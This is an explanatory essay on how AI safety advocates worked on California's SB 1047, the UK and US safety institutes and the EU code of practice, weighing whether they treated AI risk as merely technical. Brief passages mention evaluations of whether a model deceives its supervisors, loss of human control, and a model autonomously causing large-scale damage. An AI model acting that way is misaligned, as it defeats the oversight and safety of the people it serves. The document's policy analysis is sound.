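# AI safety advocates in law and government, 2023 to 2025: SB 1047, the safety institutes and the EU code of practice

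## The people, the three efforts and the question

AI safety advocates want to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as biological weapons made with AI help, large cyberattacks, or a loss of human control over AI systems. For about two decades this was mainly a concern of researchers and a few donors. Between 2023 and 2025 it reached law and government. Advocates sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, and worked on the laws that followed it. Some joined new UK and US government institutes that test AI models. Others helped draft the European Union's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI.

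Critics accuse these advocates of treating a social and political danger as an engineering problem. The advocates' turn to law seems to weaken that charge, because someone who expects a purely technical solution has no obvious need for statutes and public agencies. But they may have wanted the statutes only to make companies adopt the technical solution.

### The safety community and its edges

The safety community consists of the people and organisations whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It includes research groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, and advocacy groups, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. It also includes some employees of the companies that build the technology, as well as funders. The main one is Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving),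 a grantmaker that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace how these parts grew together. The early members came from transhumanist and rationalist circles and thought that aligning a superhuman machine with human values was an extremely difficult technical problem. From about 2015, people closer to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, took the lead. They had more money, thought the technical problem less hopeless, and worked closely with industry. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano led the safety team at OpenAI at different times. Amodei then left to found Anthropic, a rival developer, and Christiano left to found a research non-profit. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to the field by 2023. It also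 gave $30 million to OpenAI, and members still argue over whether that grant bought influence for safety or merely sped up the technology they fear.

The AI safety community is a recognisable group with a history, but it has no membership list. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, holds that nobody can define it precisely because people belong to it by sharing a concern, much as people count as progressives or conservatives. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, define it more strictly as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. Its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Frazier's account would probably include a civil servant who worries about AI catastrophe but has never taken part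 in any of these activities, while Ahmed and colleagues' account would exclude her.

The word "safety" is also ambiguous. On the simplest definition, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that this definition fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations themselves talk. Governments have nonetheless used similar definitions. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including social and economic harms. By that standard a campaigner against biased hiring software is a safety advocate, though most such campaigners would place themselves in AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies fairness, accountability and the damage AI systems already do.

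Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly write papers with others in their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped their co-authorships. About 83 percent of the co-author links joined people of the same category. The sorting was crude because it relied on counting keywords typical of each field, and 51 percent of researchers with two or more papers had used both vocabularies. The finding is better evidence that the two groups work separately than that their ideas are separate. It also covers only researchers, and the people who lobby legislators may work across the two fields more or less often.

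Attempts to count the community face the same problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, roughly 500 of them in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One commenter, from a Cambridge research centre on the list, thought only perhaps a quarter of its 25 staff should be counted. Another thought the total missed many people at organisations without "safety" in their name.

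The list's breadth matters more for judging the community's motives. Its non-technical half includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on AI's present effects on society, as well as the European AI Office and the British and American government institutes. Those five entries make up 115 of the 489 non-technical posts. Anyone who treated the list as a membership roll would conclude that the safety community staffed the government institutes, but only because the list already includes those institutes as part of the community.

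Some of the safety advocates' allies had different concerns. SB 1047 had three sponsors, listed in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California. Economic Security California is an economic-justice group, and its director, Teri Olle, backed the bill for her own reasons, citing a market in the hands of a few corporations and the public computing cluster that the bill would create. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress launched an AI taskforce in September 2023, the same week the government named advisers to its own. *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (Computer Weekly, 2023) reported that the unions wanted new laws to protect workers' rights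 and planned an employment bill.

These groups cared about institutions and who holds power, and some of them helped the safety community win votes. Crediting their aims to the safety community would make the charge that it is narrowly technical look weaker than it is. It would also be a mistake to assume that safety advocates never shared those aims, because an advocate who accepts an ally's clause may come to value it. Readers cannot tell from a list of sponsors whether that happened.

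### Terms that recur in the laws

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The phrase is a moving target, and the UK government itself called it contested. Legislators needed something they could measure, and they settled on training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out while they train a model. A common rule of thumb gives the size of the number:

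training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens of training data)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, or close to 10²⁶, which is the threshold California chose. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Wiener's office estimated in February 2024 that a model at the Californian threshold would cost more than $100 million to train and would be substantially more powerful than any then in existence.

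Compute is useful to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a proxy for danger. Two models trained with equal compute can differ a good deal in what they can do, and better training methods let later models do more while staying below the same compute threshold.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers may check whether a model helps an untrained person plan a cyberattack, or whether it deceives the people who supervise it. The UK government stressed that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests and do not set conditions for release. A safety framework is a company's written account of the risks it tracks, the thresholds at which it acts, and the actions it takes. A company might promise not to release any model that gives real help with biological weapons until it has added protections.

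A third-party audit is a check by an outside body on whether a company follows its own framework or the law. People often confuse audits with evaluations, but an evaluation examines the model, while an audit examines the company's conduct, including whether it ran the evaluations it promised. The difference is relevant to the charge against the safety community because a movement interested only in technical fixes would have much less use for audits than for evaluations.

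### The three efforts

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The UK government announces an AI taskforce with £100 million |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turns its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute; the US government announces an institute of its own |
| February 2024 | Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
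| Autumn 2024 | Independent experts begin to draft the EU code of practice |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the code |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047 |

The three efforts gave their participants quite different powers. SB 1047 was a bill with duties and penalties, which Wiener's office presented as basic precautions for a handful of very large developers. The British institute got money, researchers and a promise of access to companies' models, but the UK government said the institute was not a regulator and would not take responsibility for any decision to release a model. The EU code falls between the two, since it is voluntary but tied to a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), offers it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, with less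 paperwork and more legal certainty. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers whose models fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

These differences limit what one can infer about advocates' motives from their work. Someone who joins a testing institute will work on tests, whatever their views on liability law. Someone who drafts a code under the AI Act must work with the obligations European legislators have already set. The sponsor of a new state bill has the most freedom of the three to decide what it requires, at least until negotiations begin.

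SB 1047 never became law, but SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. As of late 2026, the British institute is called the AI Security Institute, and the American one has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU code is in use, and the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

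### Why the policy work took off in 2023

Some people in the AI safety community were interested in policy before 2023, but technical research dominated. Campos and Schiff date the shift toward policy to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when politicians and the public began to pay attention to AI. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, then left Google and spoke publicly about the dangers of AI.

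On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement did not specify what governments should do about the risk, so people who wanted better alignment research could sign it alongside people who wanted licences for AI companies or a ban. It explains why ministers and legislators started looking for advice, but not what advice they got.

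Money is the other usual explanation, and here the timing is less neat than people often suppose. Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for policy and governance. The funder's own chief executive gives a more modest picture of that year. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, reports that the expansion of its work on catastrophic risks in 2023 was "more about staffing than funding", and that grants in this area had not yet risen much. (The two can both be true, if policy took a larger share of a total that barely grew.)

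Some of the crucial spending came earlier. Open Philanthropy had recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort of a fellowship that trained people in technology policy and placed them with host organisations to work on AI or biosecurity. Politico (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had also "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in government. The fellows were already in place when Congress turned to AI in 2023. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed Politico's finding that more than a dozen worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three of them were in the offices of the senators who led on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

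The arrangement drew criticism immediately. Some of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest in the funder's ties to AI companies, and some feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would bind those companies sooner. The Horizon Institute replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for their views, the Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Both sides were arguing about who pays and who gains access. A list of placements doesn't show whether the fellows thought of AI risk as a technical problem, which is a separate question.

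Berger believes that without the early spending, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help and policymakers would have moved more slowly. He also credits grantees with contributions to the Bletchley summit and the October 2023 US executive order on AI. A funder has every reason to think so, and no one can test what would have happened without the grants. The claim is still plausible, because officials who need expertise quickly tend to take it from whoever has it ready. Berger adds that the grantees "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely the risks are and how best to address them, which is a reason to be wary of describing a single community view.

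The number of policy jobs grew, though the figures are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compares its totals with a 2022 estimate of about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. The non-technical share rose from a quarter to about 45 percent in three years, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. Of the 45 organisations on the non-technical list, 20 were founded in 2023 or later. The "non-technical" label also obscures what kind of work people do, since it includes lawyers who draft highly technical rules requiring companies to test their models.

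### The question

Academic accounts of the field are similarly ambiguous. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how safety research took in new subjects, such as system safety and "technical AI governance", after critics said its focus on technology had pushed aside AI's wider effects on society. Researchers may have changed their minds about what kind of problem AI risk is, or they may have found a new place to apply their old approach.

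The question is what the safety community wanted from the laws and institutions it helped build between 2023 and 2025. On the vehicle reading, it valued them as a way to get companies to adopt technical measures they might otherwise skip, such as capability tests and safeguards inside the model. On the ends reading, it valued them for their own sake, for instance because they give the public a say over a technology that a few firms control. On the broader-means reading, it valued them for results that need not be technical, such as legal liability, evidence about what companies are doing, or the power to stop a release.

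## The solutionism charge and what would test it

Solutionism means assuming that a problem has a technical solution before asking whether it does. Critics now accuse AI safety of solutionism, a charge they took from an argument within AI ethics. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues criticised their own field, in which computer scientists try to build algorithms that treat people fairly. They described five mistakes, or "traps", that researchers make when they study a model's inputs and outputs but leave out the people and organisations around it.

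### The solutionism trap

The main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its makers might guarantee that its scores show only a small disparity between racial groups. But a judge decides who goes to jail, and judges don't follow the scores consistently, so fair scores can still lead to unfair detention. A careful engineer could respond by also modelling the judges, then the prosecutors and the police. The software might improve each time, but the engineer would fall into the solutionism trap by never asking whether the court should use it at all.

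Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which more modelling won't help. In the first, people disagree about what the goal means, or its meaning keeps shifting. Code needs a fixed definition, so the programmer has to take a side. This happened with COMPAS, a risk score for American courts. Journalists at ProPublica called it unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while its maker called it fair because its accuracy was equal across them. Mathematics can't settle which definition a court should use. In the second situation, the setting is too complex to model because too much about it is unknown or impossible to measure. Approximations are then as likely to make things worse as better.

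AI safety arguably has both problems. People disagree about how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable and who may impose it on whom, and nobody has a usable model of how society would respond to far more capable machines.

Selbst and colleagues advise designers to include at least one technical element and one social element, such as an organisation or a regulation, in the system they study. They recommend this mainly to keep designers from studying too small a system, but say it also helps against solutionism. It doesn't fully prevent solutionism, since an engineer could include the judge in the model and still never doubt that the court needs the software. More directly, they advise designers to ask first whether a technical solution suits the situation. For the court software, that means comparing it with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as releasing defendants who face non-violent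 charges. Sometimes the software should be dropped. If it still looks like the best option, or if the law requires it, the work can go ahead.

The difference between these two pieces of advice is large for AI legislation. A bill that combines safety tests with a public agency has a technical and a social element almost by definition, but its authors may still have failed to ask whether companies should build the models at all.

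### How critics carried the charge to AI safety

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied the five traps to research on AI safety, fairness, and robots and vehicles that work around people. They thought safety researchers focused largely on aligning AI systems with human values. They called one method, in which the machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour, a "largely technical approach". But they credited the field with thinking on a longer and wider scale than most engineers do, and with discussing policy vigorously.

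The 2021 criticism by Andrus and colleagues covers all three fields and predates the community's turn to legislation, so it is weak evidence about what safety advocates wanted from a bill in 2024. Its change to the definition of solutionism matters more. In 2019, Selbst and colleagues defined the trap as failing to see that the best solution may involve no technology. Andrus and colleagues defined it as believing that technical solutions alone can solve social and political problems. Someone who wants compulsory tests and a public agency to enforce them plainly doesn't believe in technical solutions alone, but may never have considered doing without the technology. The 2019 definition can therefore apply to an advocate whom the 2021 definition excludes.

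*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science* a few months before the Bletchley summit, brought the charge into policy. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting head of the White House science office. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety could not answer critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies people and institutions together with machines, could limit the dangers. They also noted reports that large AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

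Nelson later made the same complaint about the British institute. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes her as saying that it had tried to narrow safety to technical issues about future advanced systems. The British government's own definition included social and economic harms, so her complaint has to rest on what the institute did. In the same article, Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a narrow use of "safety". He wants different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks use it to lend fairly, because they are different problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take nearly the opposite view, that a serious commitment to preventing harm from AI means judging every effort to prevent it on its merits.

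Critics who call AI safety narrow may mean that it considers too few harms or too few remedies, and only the second complaint is a charge of solutionism. Yudkowsky cares mostly about extinction, but Albergotti notes that he has written about the possible need for airstrikes on AI data centres, which is not a software fix. In contrast, the fairness researchers whom Selbst and colleagues criticised worked on discrimination, a social harm, and tried to remove it with mathematics.

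*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, makes the most developed case about remedies. It draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has managed hazards in software-based systems for decades. System safety treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, work instructions and surroundings. A model is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but reliability is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still be used to persecute a minority. Weather models make mistakes, yet aviation can use them safely because crews update forecasts with live measurements and train for sudden changes.

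Dobbe concludes from this that developers can't make a general-purpose model safe by adding filters or further training, and that people should use simpler tools in many safety-critical settings. This conclusion may be too strong for some of the dangers that worry safety advocates most. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons reduces the risk in every setting where someone might ask, even if nobody can certify the model as safe in all of them.

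Dobbe was responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The report concentrates on technical ways of reducing risk, but as Dobbe acknowledges, it also discusses competitive pressure and how little governments know about what companies know. Experts can review technical methods without believing that nothing else is needed. Dobbe sees the same divide in the EU code of practice, whose working groups split technical from non-technical matters. Organising the work that way might have made it harder to design the two kinds of measure together, but it isn't evidence of what any of the drafters believed.

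### The argument in three premises

None of these critics set out to explain why safety advocates supported a particular law. To extend the charge to the community's legal and institutional work, a critic needs an argument along these lines:

1. The safety community sees AI risk as a technical fault, something wrong with the model that engineers could put right.
2. It values laws and public bodies only because they get the repair made.
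3. Valuing an institution in that way is solutionist.

The claim that advocates see risk as a technical fault has some historical basis, since the community's early members treated alignment as an extremely difficult technical problem. But some of its own researchers reject the idea. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argued on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, that no field of technical work, including alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. In his subtitle he promises to dispel a "myth", which suggests he thought many of his colleagues believed it. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) propose a research agenda that would extend safety work to the interactions between AI and society. One co-author is Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause.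 That letter is also awkward for the critics, because asking for a pause is one way of asking whether to build.

In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger gave two reasons safety "is not purely a technical problem". Safety is expensive, especially if a company wants to keep a human in control of what the system does. It is also a common good. The company pays the full cost of reducing the risk of human extinction but everyone shares the benefit, so it will tend to spend too little, and alignment research doesn't change that.

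Krueger's argument refutes the claim that AI risk is only a technical fault, but a critic could accept it and keep the rest of the charge. Laws against air pollution also correct a failure of incentives, and factories can comply by installing filters. An advocate might likewise want AI legislation because it would make companies pay for a technical fix.

The charge therefore depends on whether advocates value institutions *only* as vehicles. The three readings lead to different predictions. If the vehicle reading is right, advocates will care most about clauses on tests and safeguards, readily give up other clauses, and lose interest in a law if companies adopt the measures voluntarily. If the broader-means reading is right, they will also fight for clauses that change nothing inside a model, such as a right to sue or a duty to tell officials about an accident. Tests still matter on this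 reading, because a regulator can use the results as evidence. If the ends reading is right, advocates will defend the public's part in decisions even when it delays the rules or makes them less strict.

The three readings don't divide the community into camps, because one person can hold different views about different clauses. On the vehicle reading, advocates support clauses only to spread technical measures, so in principle it could be disproved by one advocate who gave up something important to keep a clause that doesn't serve that purpose. Such clauses are scarce in practice, since even whistleblower protections can help reveal that a company skipped its tests.

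### Why valuing results is not enough for solutionism

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that it is solutionist to value an institution for what it delivers. People value most regulators for their results. They want an aviation authority because they don't want planes to crash, and much of what it orders is technical, such as inspecting an engine or replacing a part. If supporting such an authority for these reasons were solutionist, the term would apply to nearly everyone who flies.

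A narrower claim avoids this problem. Support for an institution is solutionist when its supporters settled on a technical remedy before asking whether one exists, and want the institution only as far as it delivers that remedy. The institution's design can be evidence of this. An aviation authority can ground a plane that nobody knows how to repair. If advocates design an AI body that can certify safeguards but can never conclude that the safeguards don't work, or that a company should not build the model, they have assumed that a technical remedy exists.

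This version of the charge is harder for critics to prove, because they have to know something about the order in which advocates reasoned. Someone who considered a ban, a moratorium and strict liability before deciding that compulsory testing was the best option may be wrong, but is not guilty of solutionism.

The trap doesn't require technology, either. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, describes an "ethical solutionism" in which companies and universities offer principles, toolkits and training as the solution to technology's harms but leave the underlying structures unchanged. A person could make the same mistake about a government agency by assuming that once it exists, the problem is under control. Green also recalls the 1970s conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists kept the most controversial uses of genetic engineering off the agenda and redefined the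 rest as a technical matter that only biologists could credibly discuss. On that account, the biologists gained authority by calling the problem technical, because doing so kept outside regulators away. Critics of the safety community could therefore also ask who gets to decide about a danger when advocates describe it in technical terms.

### The case for institutions as ends

An institution has value of its own if it would still matter when another arrangement produced equally good results. Suppose two countries have equally few AI accidents. In one, company boards decide in private which risks the public will face. In the other, an agency decides after public hearings, publishes its reasons, and answers to the courts and an elected legislature. Anyone who would prefer the agency values something besides safety.

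One argument for that preference is that people disagree about what safety requires. Selbst and colleagues hold that communities should be able to define contested concepts together, and that fixing such a concept in code without a transparent process violates democratic ideals. They were discussing fairness, but the point also applies to acceptable risk. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide what chance the public should accept in return for cheaper software or faster medical research.

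Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, puts the argument in terms of legitimacy, the quality that gives people reason to accept a decision they dislike. A model can do exactly what its operator intends and still serve an institution at odds with public values, so regulators should examine the institution too. One proposal is for citizens' assemblies to draft the high-level principles AI systems must follow. The paper synthesizes other people's frameworks and doesn't test whether citizens would find such principles more legitimate.

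There is some evidence that AI safety research had neglected this side of the matter. In November 2023, a Stanford workshop brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, 2024). The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, noted in its summary that community advocacy groups are missing from much work on AI safety. It also asked how the public could stay involved with the rules that guide a model's training, as citizens do when they contest a constitution through lawsuits and civil disobedience. If most safety advocates had held the ends reading, those groups would probably have been included earlier.

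Fear of extinction can count for or against public participation. An advocate who fears extinction may see participation as dispensable, because hearings take time and voters might accept more risk than the advocate would. But people whose lives are at stake also have an unusually strong claim to take part in the decision. Participation can have practical benefits too, since companies and citizens may obey rules more readily when they helped shape them. Someone who supports it for that reason holds the broader-means reading. Evidence for the ends reading would be advocates who kept supporting public participation even when it meant accepting less safety.

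### When technical tools serve institutions

On the vehicle reading, law is the means and the technical measure is the goal, but some technical researchers describe their work as a means to governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines its subject as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. These can show where governments need to act, help officials choose between policies, and help with enforcement. For example, tracking progress in AI video can help officials anticipate deepfakes, and reliable ways to test a model without access to its internal workings would let outside auditors do a more thorough job. The paper's subject excludes work that directly makes AI systems safer, unless that work also supports governance.

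A testing requirement is hard to interpret because the same text could serve two purposes. A legislator may require a test so that developers find and repair faults, which fits the vehicle reading, or so that an authority has the evidence it needs to stop a dangerous release.

Reuel and colleagues also warn against solutionism by name. They write that solving every problem in their catalogue would not be enough to solve AI governance, and that some problems, such as how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions, mainly need non-technical answers. They point out that hardware for monitoring AI chips could reveal what large developers are doing but also let governments spy on ordinary users.

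How much credit the safety community should get for this is debatable. The paper's 33 authors include Bengio and several researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but also people from Hugging Face and Cohere for AI, and the paper states that being an author doesn't mean endorsing all of it. It is also easy to put a warning in an introduction, and the rest of the paper lists technical problems, as its title indicates. Still, the paper shows that by 2024 researchers close to AI policy could see technical work as serving institutions and say so in print.

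### Three classes of provision

To compare laws and codes, it helps to sort their provisions by what they govern.

| Class | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirement | What a developer must do to a model or measure on it | A shutdown function, which lets the developer turn the model off |
| Organisational duty | How a company decides, documents, reports or treats its staff | Whistleblower protection, which stops a company from punishing employees who report dangers |
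| Public power | What a body outside the company can see, judge or compel | A new regulator that can demand documents or block a release |

The sorting depends on what a provision orders, which may differ from what its supporters hoped to achieve. A shutdown function is a technical requirement, but it adds to public power if the law lets an official order its use. Whistleblower protection is an employment rule, but it adds more to public power if employees may take their concerns to a state attorney general than if they may only tell their managers. A regulator is a public power even if its only job is to check that companies ran their tests, though in that case it also fits the vehicle reading.

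Counting the clauses in each class would therefore be a poor way to measure anyone's intentions. It would also give every clause equal weight, though one sentence that lets an agency block a release may matter more than ten pages on testing. The classes are most useful for comparing drafts, because a bill that keeps its technical requirements but loses its public powers has become a different kind of bill.

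### What each kind of evidence could show

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Whether the charge is coherent, and what would count against it | What any actual advocate wanted |
| Legal text | Which classes of provision the drafters chose | Who asked for each clause, and why |
| Bargaining record | What sponsors gave up and what they defended | Whether they gave it up willingly or had no choice |
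| Staffing | Which skills an institution looked for | What its recruits believed about law and politics |
| Output | Where an institution put its effort | Whether staff chose that work or ministers did |
| Drafting record | How a text changed after people commented on it | Whether the comments caused the change |
| Stated reasons and surveys | How advocates explain themselves | Whether they are candid, and whether they are typical |
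| Experience in use | What the provisions do in practice | What their supporters expected them to do |

The bargaining record deserves the most weight, because bargaining forces advocates to give something up to keep a clause. Refusing to trade away whistleblower protection for a powerful company's neutrality is more revealing than praising whistleblowers in a press release. Even so, sponsors drop what their opponents attack hardest, and companies may attack public powers precisely because these would bind them most. If a bill loses its regulator, we cannot tell from the final text whether the cause was the advocates' indifference or the industry's fear.

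Evidence from how a law works in practice is the easiest kind to misread, because it may reflect what companies made of the law more than what legislators hoped for. A law might end up doing nothing but spreading technical tests, even though legislators wanted much more from it. Andrus and colleagues give the example of the EU's data protection law, which left some of its requirements, such as consent, badly underspecified. Powerful companies set their own standards before the law could catch up.

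### The counterfactual test

To help separate the readings, we can ask whether the institution would still have work to do if researchers solved the technical problem, or proved it unsolvable. The technical problem here is making a model reliably do what its developers intend, without dangerous unintended behaviour. Dobbe would object to calling this the problem of safety, since safety depends on much more than the model. The test still works as long as "solved" means only that models have become perfectly reliable.

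Suppose that they have. An institution that exists only to spread safeguards would still have work to do because, for the reasons of cost and incentives that Krueger gives, some companies would decline to use the solution. If the solution were also free and every company had adopted it, that institution would have no work left, but other institutions would still have plenty. A perfectly obedient model obeys whoever controls it, including a criminal or a repressive government. Courts would still have to decide who pays when someone uses a model to cause damage, and the public might still object to a few firms owning the most powerful technology in the world.

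If researchers proved the problem unsolvable, a body that could only recommend better safeguards would be close to useless. One that tests models could still measure how dangerous they are, but its findings would matter only if somebody had the power to act on them. A regulator able to block a release would become more important. The solutionism charge therefore fits the most pessimistic members of the safety community poorly. They may think about little except extinction, but the less they expect from a technical solution, the more reason they have to want a regulator that can block releases.

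Of the three examples, a shutdown function does worst on the test. It would be much less necessary if models were perfectly reliable, and it might fail when most needed if advanced models proved impossible to control. Whistleblower protection does well in both cases, since employees could report a company for misusing a reliable model or secretly training a forbidden one. How well a regulator does depends on its powers. If it can only verify that companies applied an approved safeguard, it has no role once every company uses the safeguard or if no safeguard works.

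However, the test describes an institution, and its supporters may want less from it than it can do. An advocate might back a regulator with sweeping powers solely because it will enforce capability tests. The only way to find out is to ask advocates whether they would still want a regulator if the technical problem no longer existed, and to compare their answers with what they did when a clause was under threat, since it is easy to say yes.

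## What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 and amended it on 20 March, before any committee had voted on it, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB1047*. The March version is therefore a good, though imperfect, guide to what he and the sponsors chose before they had to bargain for votes. Wiener had already been inviting comments since September 2023, when he published an outline called SB 294. His office called the outline an "intent bill", which California legislators use to start a discussion before they write the full text.

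The fullest summary of the March version is the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the bill's first hearing on 2 April.

### Which models it covered

The bill placed most of its duties on developers of "covered models". A model was covered if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or if its developer used enough computing power to expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The second rule allowed for better training methods. A model trained in 2027 with a fifth as much compute would still be covered if its developer could expect it to match the 2024 model.

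Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10²⁵ operations. Tests suggested that those models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs, so he thought it prudent to require testing once models reached ten times that amount, or 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold for its reporting rules.

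SB 1047 focused mainly on how companies develop AI models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out, and its duties would have applied even before training began. Other state bills dealt with what AI systems produce, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions.

### The positive safety determination

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out the model having, or coming close to having, a "hazardous capability". The developer would have had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model, such as further training or the removal of safeguards.

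A hazardous capability was the ability to enable any of these harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone creates or uses
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more
- damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a human
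- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A model that only repeated information an attacker could easily find elsewhere would not have met this definition. But a capability would have counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring it out.

The original bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), allowed a developer to make the determination before training a model if the developer expected it to do worse on every relevant benchmark than another model already known to be safe. Few frontier developers could have used this route, since they usually train new models to beat the old ones. The Senate committee also expected that most developers could not make the determination before training.

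A developer that made this determination would have had to certify the basis for it to the state under penalty of perjury, and would then have been exempt from most of the remaining duties. The March amendments added protection for honest mistakes, provided the developer reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. But a determination was unreasonable if it ignored a foreseeable risk, including one that a rival with a comparable model or the US AI Safety Institute had already identified. A finding by the federal institute could therefore have changed a company's legal position in California.

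### Duties when a developer could not rule out danger

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model. First it had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. It had to follow "covered guidance", which included federal standards, guidance from a new state agency and recognised industry practice. It also had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests that would rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and specify when the developer would shut the model down. Senior staff had to make sure the company followed the protocol, with audits "through third parties as appropriate".

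After training, the developer had to test the model. If the tests ruled out hazardous capabilities, the developer could make the determination then. If they didn't, it could still release the model with reasonable safeguards against critical harm. It also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace any harm to the model and the person using it.

Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to certify compliance and describe the remaining risks. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters), a critical failure of its controls, or sustained unsafe behaviour that no user had requested.

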